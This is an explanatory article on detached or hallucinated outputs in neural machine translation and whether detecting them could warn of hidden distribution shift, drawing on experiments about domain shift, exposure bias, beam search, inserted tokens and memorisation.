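# Outputs Detached from Their Input as a Signal of Hidden Distribution Shift

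## What detached outputs and hidden distribution shift are

Neural machine translation systems are neural networks that learn to translate from large collections of paired sentences. Their output is usually fluent and often accurate, but they occasionally produce a well-formed sentence unrelated to the input. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, found examples in a German–English system. It translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows on the view, breathing deeply and marvelling as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." It produced the same sentence for a remark about mobile phones that seem able to do everything except laundry and vacuuming, and again, followed by a sentence about a clean and comfortable room, for a remark about the space in a two-person van.

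A detached output is one whose content bears little or no relation to its source, the text, audio or image given to the model. Most researchers call it a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces that word to translation research, where it first meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Writers on summarisation then used it for statements that a document does not support, and people now use it for almost any falsehood from a chatbot. "Detached output" keeps the older, narrower sense. These outputs occur far more often when the input is unlike the training data, so software that detects them might also be able to warn that the model is working outside the conditions of its training.

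### Kinds of detachment

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) divides hallucinations that arise without any tampering with the input into two kinds. Detached outputs are fluent but completely inadequate, while oscillatory outputs are inadequate and repeat the same words or phrases. Guerreiro and colleagues kept the oscillatory kind but found that many of the fluent cases preserve something of the source, so they separated fully detached outputs, such as the friendly staff example, from strongly detached ones. In their example of strong detachment, a complaint that tickets for buses and the underground are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station," which keeps the city but loses the complaint. In their oscillatory example, a definition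 of the term aporia became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." An oscillatory output can be fully or only partly detached.

A wrong name or date can be a serious error in a translation, but Guerreiro and colleagues do not count it as detachment, because it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. An omission leaves out part of the source while the rest of the output still follows it. *HalOmi*, a set of human-annotated translations in 18 language directions by Dale, Voita and colleagues, also separates omissions from unrelated content. The distinction is essential for a warning system, because a translator that writes "Hamburg" where the source has "Homburg" is still using its source.

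*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites the same taxonomy but creates its artificial "strongly detached" examples by swapping names and distorting numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude name errors, so rates of strong detachment can't safely be compared across papers.

General-purpose language models now translate too, and many of their failures are subtler. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026), a study of commercial translation, added categories for partially and minimally detached outputs. In a minimally detached output, only a word or two has no basis in the source. For example, a Dutch output named North Korea where the English source had "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates source detachment, which covers invented additions and repetition, from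 instruction detachment, where the model leaves the text untranslated or writes in the wrong language.

The cruder kinds still occur, at least in languages that are rare in training data. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a sentence to translate from Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. The sentence was about time limits on surveillance, but the output was about people's ten fingers and ten toes. Google's Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about Panama's face-mask rule into one about the Panama Papers, the same kind of error as in the Stockholm hotel example.

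All these labels come from a reader's comparison of two texts, so they don't establish what happened inside the model. For instance, Vasileva and Sim count refusals to translate as detached, including an apology for not translating a line with strong profanity. But the profanity triggered the apology, so the source strongly influenced that output. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Professional translators judged their examples detached, but the study did not measure whether the model itself was detached from the source when it generated them.

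### How a neural translator writes a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the standard design for machine translation, which combines an encoder and a decoder. Both work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns the source tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, based on the encoder's representation of the source and the tokens it has already generated. In their example, which translates "The green witch arrived" into Spanish, the decoder generates "Llegó", takes that word as input, generates "la", and continues with "bruja" and "verde" until it produces an end marker.

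More exactly, the decoder computes at each step a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Write $x$ for the source and $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ for the tokens of the output. The token probability at step $t$ is the probability of $y_t$ given the source and all the earlier tokens, and the probability of the whole translation is the product of these:

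$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Token probabilities are below one, so their product shrinks as the sentence gets longer. To compare sentences of different lengths, researchers average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This average is the sequence log-probability.

The formula also allows for detachment, because it conditions each token on both the source $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ without fixing how much each must count. Anyone who has read hotel reviews could guess that "helpful" comes after "The staff were very friendly and" without seeing the German. A high token probability late in a sentence may therefore depend mostly on the preceding English and very little on the source.

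Cross-attention is the part of the decoder that takes in information from the source. Earlier designs compressed the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers, and UC Berkeley's lecture slides *Sequence-to-sequence modeling* present attention as the solution to that bottleneck. At each step the decoder gives every source token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and takes in the encoder's representations in those proportions. When it writes "bruja", most of the weight should ideally be on "witch". Real models compute many such sets of weights in parallel; the one that Guerreiro and colleagues studied has six decoder layers with eight sets in each. Because each set always sums to one, a detached output can only appear in the weights as attention in odd places, such as on a full stop, rather than as an absence of attention.

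### Distribution shift, and what keeps it hidden

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it now receives. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Müller, Rios and Sennrich deliberately created one by training a German–English translator only on medical text, then testing it on medical text, law, IT documentation, film subtitles and the Koran. About 2% of the words in the medical test set were missing from the training data, compared with 18% to 20% in the IT, subtitle and Koran sets. The translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 61.5 for medicine, 25.3 for law, 17.1 for IT, 3.4 for subtitles and 1.1 for the Koran.

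The outputs read like a medicine leaflet. A German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" became one beginning "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) used the same data and got "Do not drive or use machines" from a verse that tells believers not to listen to those who deny the truth, an output that kept only the "not" from the verse and took the rest from the leaflets.

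Shift is easy to confuse with plain difficulty. As a check, Müller and colleagues trained a second system on all five kinds of text. Its score rose to 62.3 on law, as good as on medicine, and to 44.7 on IT, so unfamiliarity had caused most of the trouble with those two. Its scores on the Koran and the subtitles rose only to 15.9 and 18.5. Müller and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar texts were not inherently harder to translate, which seems too strong for the Koran and the subtitles. The comparison does show that shift is a relation between a model's training and its input, so a page of law that is unfamiliar to one system can be routine for another. A model's competent regime is the range of inputs on which its measured performance holds, which for the first system was little more than medical text.

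A shift is hidden when the people who run the system have not noticed it. One reason they may not notice is that they have nothing to check the outputs against. Every BLEU score above needed a human translation of the same text, and Bansal and colleagues caught the fingers and toes because their test set included human translations. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that such references are not available in live use. Builders also cannot always prepare for the new material, because they may not know in advance what people will use a system for.

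The other reason is that the output reads well. Statistical translation systems, the generation before neural ones, tended to fail visibly. On the Koran, Müller and colleagues judged 2% of the statistical system's sentences fluent, against 36% of the neural system's, although their BLEU scores were almost equally low. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) warns that this fluency can misinform users. People who need a translation because they cannot read the source will have trouble noticing that it is wrong.

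### Three claims, and what an alarm is worth

The proposal to use detachment as a warning of hidden shift combines three claims:

1. Distribution shift causes detachment.
2. Signals inside the model reveal detachment.
3. An alarm based on those signals therefore indicates distribution shift.

The first two have early support. In a small manual check, Müller and colleagues found fluent but inadequate output in 35% of cases outside the training domain and 2% within it. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) cites work that links detached outputs to a low contribution from the source and too much reliance on the words already written.

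An alarm does not prove that the distribution has shifted, even if shift causes detachment and the signals reveal it, because other things cause detachment too. Raunak and colleagues produced it by mixing mismatched sentence pairs into the training data. The "friendly staff" output came from a test with no deliberate shift. Guerreiro and colleagues took its German sentences from the same collection as the training data and filtered out the noisy ones first. The absence of an alarm does not prove safety either. About two thirds of the outputs outside the medical domain were not fluent inventions, so an alarm tuned to detachment would not be expected to flag them.

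How often an alarm is correct also depends on the detector's error rates and on how common detached outputs are. A detachment detector scores each output and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold chosen by its operator. Suppose it scores 10,000 translations, of which 200 are detached. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are detached, is then 2%. If the detector flags 180 of the 200, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 490 of the 9,800 other translations, its false alarm rate is 5%. The operator then sees 670 alarms, of which only 180, about 27%, point to a detached output.

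Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison pairs one bad case with one good one, the AUROC stays the same whether bad cases make up half of the stream or a thousandth of it. When bad cases are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

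Realistic base rates may be well below 2%. Müller and colleagues put 2% of the human reference translations in the same category as the inventions, so their in-domain figure may be mostly judging noise. Wu and colleagues had four commercial language models each translate about four million English sentences into widely used languages. They verified 5,435 failures among the 16 million outputs, or roughly one in 3,000, though their filtering will have missed some. At that rate, the detector above would raise about 500 alarms per 10,000 translations, of which about three would be correct.

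If the input shifts so that 35% of the 10,000 translations are detached, the detector raises 3,475 alarms at the same recall and false alarm rate. That is five times as many as at a base rate of 2%, and nine in ten are correct. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence, but a jump in the number of alarms is hard to miss. This calculation assumes that the shift leaves recall and the false alarm rate unchanged, which may not hold when the threshold is set on familiar text, as Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The jump by itself also wouldn't identify the cause, since a faulty new version of the model could produce the same rise with no change in the input.

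## Theory: why unfamiliar input can lose its influence on the output

A neural translator is a language model that predicts the next word in the target language, with a representation of the source as an extra input. Müller and colleagues use this description to explain how the output can become detached from the source. Statistical translation systems have an explicit mechanism that makes them cover the whole source sentence, but neural decoders do not. If the representation of a sentence is unlike those in training, the decoder can ignore it and still produce good English. Outside the training domain, only 4% of their statistical system's outputs were fluent but inadequate, far fewer than for the neural system. Even so, 57% of the statistical system's outputs there were inadequate.

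Training can encourage the decoder to neglect the source. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure in which highly predictive output prefixes "explain away" the input. The phrase comes from probability theory, where observing one possible cause of an effect makes the others less probable (*Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks*, 2018). If the lawn is wet, for example, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. In translation, when the earlier output words are enough to predict the next one, the prediction error is already small, so the model learns little from that training step about using the source.

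### Measuring dependence on the source

One way to measure how much an output depended on its source is to compare its probability with and without that source:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Suppose a translation model has written "The staff were very friendly and", and gives "helpful" a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.55 without it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.09 nats. If the model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.02 without it in another sentence, the difference is 3.4 nats, because the source made the word 30 times as probable. The token probability with the source is 0.60 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

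Bayes' rule gives the measure a second meaning. Yu and colleagues start from the identity $p(y \mid x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)/p(x)$. Dividing by $p(y)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

The right-hand side measures how much seeing the output raises the probability of the source. A sentence about friendly staff gives no clue that the original was about mobile phones, so it should score near zero. Yu and colleagues built their translator around $p(x \mid y)$ so that it would favour outputs that make their inputs probable.

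In practice, $p(y)$ has to be approximated, because it is the translator's probability for the output averaged over all possible sources, which nobody can compute. A separate language model can stand in for it, but its probabilities may differ from the translator's for reasons unrelated to the source. Running the translator on a blank source avoids that problem, but a blank source is itself an unfamiliar input.

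A low value for a single token is often harmless. For example, "of" is easy to predict after "in front" without the source. A high value does not mean the translation is right. A translator that renders the German word "Gift", which means poison, as "gift" is wrong even though it relies heavily on the source.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The decoder's freedom to ignore the source does not explain why it should do so more often on unfamiliar text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a possible reason. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend towards the single prediction that would have been best if it could not see its input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

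$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training minimises, and $f$ is a single prediction used for every example.

The constant output depends on the loss function. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct label, and their constant output is the frequency of each label in the training data. A classifier trained on 70 cats and 30 dogs would output 70% cat and 30% dog. With a Gaussian loss, the network predicts a mean and a spread, and the constant output is the mean and spread of all the training labels. A network that estimates age from photographs would fall back on the average age with a wide margin of error. With squared error, the constant output is only the average label,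 so the prediction doesn't show any uncertainty.

For classifiers, reversion can be written in terms of the log-ratio. Kang and colleagues measure the distance between a prediction and the constant by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

Since $P(y)$ here is the label frequency, this is the previous section's log-ratio averaged over the labels the classifier might give. The average is zero if the classifier reverts completely.

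They trained networks on eight datasets. Seven contained images: two general collections (CIFAR10 and ImageNet), household objects, animals, other objects, skin lesions and faces. The eighth contained Amazon reviews. The shifted test sets included noisy and blurred pictures, sketches of the same objects, patients from other countries and reviews by other users. To score how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. For each test input, the classifier estimated the probability that it came from the test set, and the score was the average of these probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly.

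As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant for all three losses, in both convolutional networks and transformers. In the networks with a Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew with the shift. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just produce smaller output numbers, which would also flatten a classifier's probabilities.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues included only reviews that the model had misclassified in the shifted Amazon set. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant. The results are also averages over whole test sets, so they don't establish that any particular unfamiliar input causes reversion. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a test set made up of one distinctive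 part of the training data would score as unfamiliar even though the network handles it well.

### How the input's signal fades

Kang and colleagues attribute reversion to how each layer transforms its input. The layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by a matrix of weights, then adds a fixed list of numbers, called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few directions, and features from familiar inputs mostly lie along them. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, and the multiplication discards that part.

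For example, suppose a layer uses only the first of two coordinates. A familiar input with features (5, 0) and an unfamiliar one with features (3, 4) have the same length, but the layer passes on 5 from the familiar input and 3 from the unfamiliar one. If four layers in a row each kept 60% of the signal, only 13% would remain. The biases do not depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output.

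This explains why the output becomes constant, but not why the constant should be the optimal one. To check that, Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if all the features at a late layer were zero. The result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also directly observed the features shrinking in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, when they rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. They saw the same trends in a larger ImageNet model.

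The mathematical results cover a much simpler case, in which deep networks are trained on two-class problems by an idealised gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and have no biases except, in one result, at the last layer. Kang and colleagues prove that if such a network is deep and wide enough, each layer has a single narrow direction, and features outside it lead to a small final output. The claim that real unfamiliar inputs miss this direction is a hypothesis. They also prove that the last layer's bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. This bias approximates the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

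Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial images of digits, altered to mislead the classifier, were less familiar than the originals but produced larger features and predictions further from the constant. Blurring made the age estimator's predictions revert toward the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, raised its age estimates. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the network was still responding to its input, in which the noise looked like evidence of age.

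### Networks that extrapolate instead

Older theory suggests that unfamiliar input keeps its influence on the output. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) review proofs that ReLU networks become linear far from their training data and can be arbitrarily confident there. They also trained a small network to compute $x^2$ for values between −3 and 3, then gave it 200. It returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, but it reached that answer by continuing a trend in the input.

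They reconcile the two pictures by distinguishing two kinds of network. Networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation diverge, while the networks that revert have many inputs and either normalisation or a softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. The softmax is the weakest part of this explanation, because keeping every probability between zero and one doesn't prevent a classifier from giving a wrong label a probability close to one.

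Normalisation has firmer support. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's features to a standard size, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. With a single such layer, the expected output stays bounded at any distance. Transformers, the usual design for translation and language models, normally contain many of these layers, so unbounded outputs are less of a concern for them. However, a bounded output may still be far from the optimal constant.

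Layer normalisation also complicates the account of fading features, because it restores a shrunken list of features to standard size. The account can still hold if the part of the features that depends on the input shrinks relative to the constant part, since rescaling both leaves their proportions unchanged. Kang and colleagues found much the same trends in small image networks with layer normalisation as in those without it.

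### From a label to a sentence

A classifier has one input, but a translator's decoder has two, the source and the words already written. If only the source loses its influence, the fallback prediction still varies with the earlier words. Under cross-entropy, the best such prediction is the frequency with which each token followed those words in training, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. A translator that falls back on these frequencies should write ordinary text of the kind it was trained on, as the medical translator did when it turned verses of the Koran into leaflet sentences. If a system always picks the most probable continuation, it should also start to produce the same sentence for unrelated sources, as happened with the "friendly staff" output, which appeared for two such sources.

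A reverting classifier usually becomes less confident, but a reverting translator may be unsure only about how to begin, because its first few words make the next ones easy to predict. If the first token of a 20-token detached output has a probability of 0.05 and the rest have 0.8, the average log-probability per token is −0.36, the same as for a sound translation in which every token has a probability of 0.7. Exposure bias, a weakness that comes from training only on correct earlier words, could strengthen the effect.

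*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) provides some direct evidence that language models have a fallback of this kind. It reports neurons in the final layer that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, predictions were closer to these frequencies when the model was less certain. Token frequencies are the optimal constant prediction for a model given no context. But the study examined uncertainty in general, in models with no separate source, so it does not show that distribution shift triggers the fallback.

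### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model on a broad collection of text, then finetune it on a smaller set of example answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the fallback for such a model comes from a particular part of the finetuning data, the examples that require knowledge it does not have. It can't easily learn to answer these correctly, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually receive. The best such blind guess is

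$$P_{\text{unf}} = \underset{P}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$. This is the optimal constant solution again, calculated over the unfamiliar examples only.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, measuring how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the model answered it before finetuning. In one multiple-choice experiment, the target answers to unfamiliar finetuning questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both finetuned models answered most familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

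Kang and colleagues finetuned a model on short trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know". The model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model finetuned on the true answers made up answers to them. A control model was finetuned with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, and how often it refused did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was.

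Rewards can also determine a model's default output on unfamiliar input. When a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, a random guess among four options was worth −1.75 points on average. Models learned to guess when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when it carried no penalty.

A later experiment supports this account in longer answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, finetuned Qwen 3 4B on versions of the same data that differed in how many of the factual claims the model already knew. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked for biographies of 500 people:

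| Known claims in finetuning answers | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the training data was constant, so the change came from the answers. But the answers also differed in how many claims they contained, which Becker and colleagues could not hold fixed. Almost all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, which suggests that even a moderate share of unknown claims teaches the model to guess.

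On questions that contained invented words, a model trained with the full method refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after ordinary finetuning. However, 37% of that model's refusals were to questions that had an answer.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation for a related problem, in which finetuning makes a model fail on questions it used to answer correctly. If finetuning simply taught the model to answer regardless of what it knows, any new facts should do similar damage. But when they taught a model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in, accuracy on known places fell by 10.3 percentage points if the new names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and by only 2.1 points if they were random identifiers. With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39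 points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that similar names interfere with one another. For example, a model that learns "Bergadena is in Greece" and then places Milan in Greece has been misled by the resemblance between the names. Their finding shows that not every fabricated answer is a default. It does not refute the blind-guess account, which concerns questions that the model could never answer.

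It is still unclear how far the results on classifiers apply to free text. Choosing among four letters is close to classification, and the trivia experiment sorted answers only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", so it could not show whether the incorrect answers ignored the question. A longer example from Kang and colleagues suggests that incorrect answers can still draw on the question. They asked a finetuned model for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, and it described Sam as a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The name Sam came from the question, and the other details were typical of plot summaries. Kang and colleagues leave such partly familiar questions for future work.

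### What a detector should and should not catch

If unfamiliar input loses its influence, the log-ratio should fall over the whole output, and removing the source should change little. Researchers have tried this with images and audio. Different sources should also begin to receive similar outputs, which an operator could count without access to the model's internals. A low sequence log-probability is a less dependable sign, since the uncertainty may be limited to the opening words.

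Suppose a model trained to refuse unfamiliar questions says "I don't know" to 10% of all questions, and gives that answer a probability of 90% on a particular unfamiliar one. The log-ratio is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 nats, which looks like strong dependence on the question, but the answer depends only on the question being unfamiliar. For such a model, a rise in refusals would be a better warning than a fall in the log-ratio.

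The theory predicts that a system checking only whether the output depends on the input will raise no alarm when the model uses its input wrongly. Examples include the age estimator that apparently mistook noise for wrinkles, adversarial images, and the misplaced Milan. These errors can be as serious as a detached output.

The theory also predicts no signal when the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Kang and colleagues' work on reversion assumes that each input keeps its correct answer and only the mix of inputs shifts. Suppose a government renames its ministries in English but not in German. A translation model trained before the change would keep translating the familiar German names into the old English ones, with a high log-ratio and high confidence.

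## Controlled experiments: what makes translation models detach

If unfamiliar text has less influence on a translation model's output, the same model should produce detached output more often when researchers give it an unfamiliar kind of text. Several groups have tested this with models small enough to train repeatedly. Other groups kept the kind of text the same and also produced detached output, either by changing one word of the input or by corrupting part of the training data.

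### A medical translator on other kinds of text

Müller and colleagues trained their German–English translation model on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences. To measure detachment, the main author graded a random sample of 100 sentences from each kind of text, without knowing whether a translation came from the neural system, the statistical system or a human. The author judged adequacy by comparing the translation with the source, and fluency by reading the translation alone. A translation counted as hallucinated if it was inadequate and at least partly fluent.

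The neural translator's rates of 2% on medical text and 35% on the other four kinds come from this grading. With samples of this size, chance could move the 35% by about five percentage points in either direction, far less than the difference between the two rates. The category is broader than detachment because it also includes fluent sentences that badly misread their source, so the 35% probably includes some outputs that did draw on the source.

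Unknown words explain only part of the failure, since the IT texts had about as many of them as the Koran and the subtitles but much higher BLEU scores. Müller and colleagues report no hallucination rate for the control system trained on all five kinds of text, so that system provides only indirect evidence of a link between unfamiliar text and detached translations.

Wang and Sennrich repeated the test on the same data with two native speakers of German as annotators. For two versions of the translator, they found that 33% and 35% of translations were detached outside the medical domain, compared with 1% and 2% within it. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, their rates were almost the same as those from the original test, which a single author had annotated, and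 this is reassuring.

The rate also depends on the training data. Wang, Liu and Lam (2023), in *Progressive Translation*, found a rate of 39% for another medical translator but only 11% for one trained on TED talks. The TED translator was trained on 180,000 sentence pairs and the medical one on 600,000, so a larger training set does not explain the lower rate. The variety of subjects in TED talks may have helped. The TED translator was also tested on IT, law and medicine but not on the Koran or subtitles, where medical translators do worst.

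Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, had a program do the counting. They trained an English–German translator on 4.5 million sentence pairs, treated news as its home domain, and flagged any output that had almost no words in common with the human translation:

| Kind of text | Flagged outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 868 of 2,000 | 43% |
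| Subtitles | 679 of 2,000 | 34% |
| Koran | 510 of 2,000 | 26% |
| Medical | 355 of 2,000 | 18% |
| TED talks | 652 of 7,883 | 8% |
| Law | 121 of 2,000 | 6% |

A program of this kind can't distinguish a detached output from a good translation that uses different words. It is most likely to confuse the two when the text is very short, such as a menu command of one or two words, which may be why IT has the highest share. Yan and colleagues give no figure for news, so the table compares unfamiliar texts with one another and does not measure the effect of leaving the home domain. But if the differences are even roughly right, some shifts cause far less detachment than others, and a news translator that began to receive legal text would produce few detached outputs for a detector to find.

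### Exposure bias and the opening words

Exposure bias arises because the decoder is trained to continue only from correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own, some of which may be wrong. A model trained this way may rely too much on its earlier words, so that a bad opening leads the rest of the sentence away from the source.

To look for this effect, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the medical translator assigned to sentences unrelated to the source. For each source from outside the medical domain, they paired the correct translation with a random medical sentence of the same length, called a distractor, and calculated the average token probability at each position. The correct translations were clearly more probable than the distractors only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable.

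The pattern was similar on medical sources, except that the correct translation had a much larger lead over the distractor in the first few tokens, so a detached sentence was unlikely to catch up. On this account, the translator relies too much on its earlier words with any text, but this leads to detachment when unfamiliar text makes the opening uncertain.

To test whether exposure bias was responsible, they continued the translator's training with a method that avoids it. Minimum risk training has the model generate whole translations and penalises it according to how bad they are. It minimises the expected loss

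$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\tilde{y}$ is a translation that the model might generate, $y$ is the human translation, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between them. Nobody can add up all possible translations, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four for each source. They set $\Delta$ to one minus a version of the BLEU score.

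Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate outside the medical domain from 35% to 29%. For a translator that already used label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme probabilities, the rate fell from 33% to 26%. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 outputs judged per system. BLEU on medical text changed by at most 0.1 points, so testing only on familiar text would not have shown the improvement.

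After this training, the gap in probability between correct translations and distractors was wider at later positions, as the explanation predicts. But the method also makes the model optimise whole sentences instead of single words, which may account for part of the benefit. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at most one contributor.

How a translator searches for its output also matters. With a beam size of 1, it takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. With a larger beam, it keeps several unfinished translations and then chooses the one with the best total score. Suppose the correct first word has a probability of 0.3 and the first word of a leaflet sentence has 0.02. If each of the next 19 words has a probability of 0.4 in the correct translation and 0.5 in the leaflet sentence, the whole leaflet sentence is more than four times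 as probable. A beam of 1 would drop the leaflet sentence at the first word, but a wide beam might keep it long enough to choose it.

Wang and Sennrich found the following hallucination rates outside the medical domain:

| Training | Beam 1 | Beam 4 | Beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

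The figures for beams of 1 and 50 come from 200 outputs per system, so small differences between them mean little. But the rate rises from left to right in all four rows, and in the third it grows by almost half with no change in the input. An operator monitoring detachment on text like this would need to know that the search settings had not changed before attributing a rise to a new kind of input.

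### One extra word

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) produced detached translations by inserting a single extra token into the source, a much smaller change than a new domain. Later papers cite their paper, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, as Lee et al. *Hallucination*, an online summary of this line of research, describes the procedure. The researchers first discarded sentences that the system already translated badly. They then inserted a common, mid-frequency or rare word, or a punctuation mark, at the beginning, middle or end of each remaining sentence. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one.

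According to the summary, the researchers could make the system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set when it chose the most probable word at each step, and on 48% when it used beam search. The system was recurrent, a design that preceded the transformer. A very small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. The researchers were searching for tokens that would cause a failure, so the 73% is not the risk from one stray word.

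Beam search helped here, whereas wider beams did harm in Wang and Sennrich's experiment. This may be because the system could translate the sentences in this test. If an extra token spoils the most probable opening, a beam that keeps several openings can recover, because a good one is still among them. On unfamiliar text, none of the openings may be good.

The most effective remedy was to train the model on sentences with extra tokens inserted. According to the summary, however, this protected the model mainly against the token types and positions it had seen in training, which limits its value against unexpected shifts.

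### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues asked which sentences break when someone adds a word. Their hypothesis was that these are sentences the model has memorised, meaning that it translates them well only because those very sentences were in its training data. They measured this by training ten German–English models on different random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The memorisation value of pair $i$ is

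$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \notin S]$$

where $S$ is the subset a model trained on, and $M_i$ measures how closely the model's translation of sentence $i$ matches the human one. For example, if models that saw a pair average 0.9 on it and models that did not see it average 0.2, its memorisation value is 0.7.

One experiment compared the 100 most memorised sentences with 100 random ones from the rest of the training data. Each sentence was tested with 30 tokens chosen from the most common in the data, inserted one at a time at the start. At least one token caused a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only 1 of the random ones. The memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations in about 3,000 attempts.

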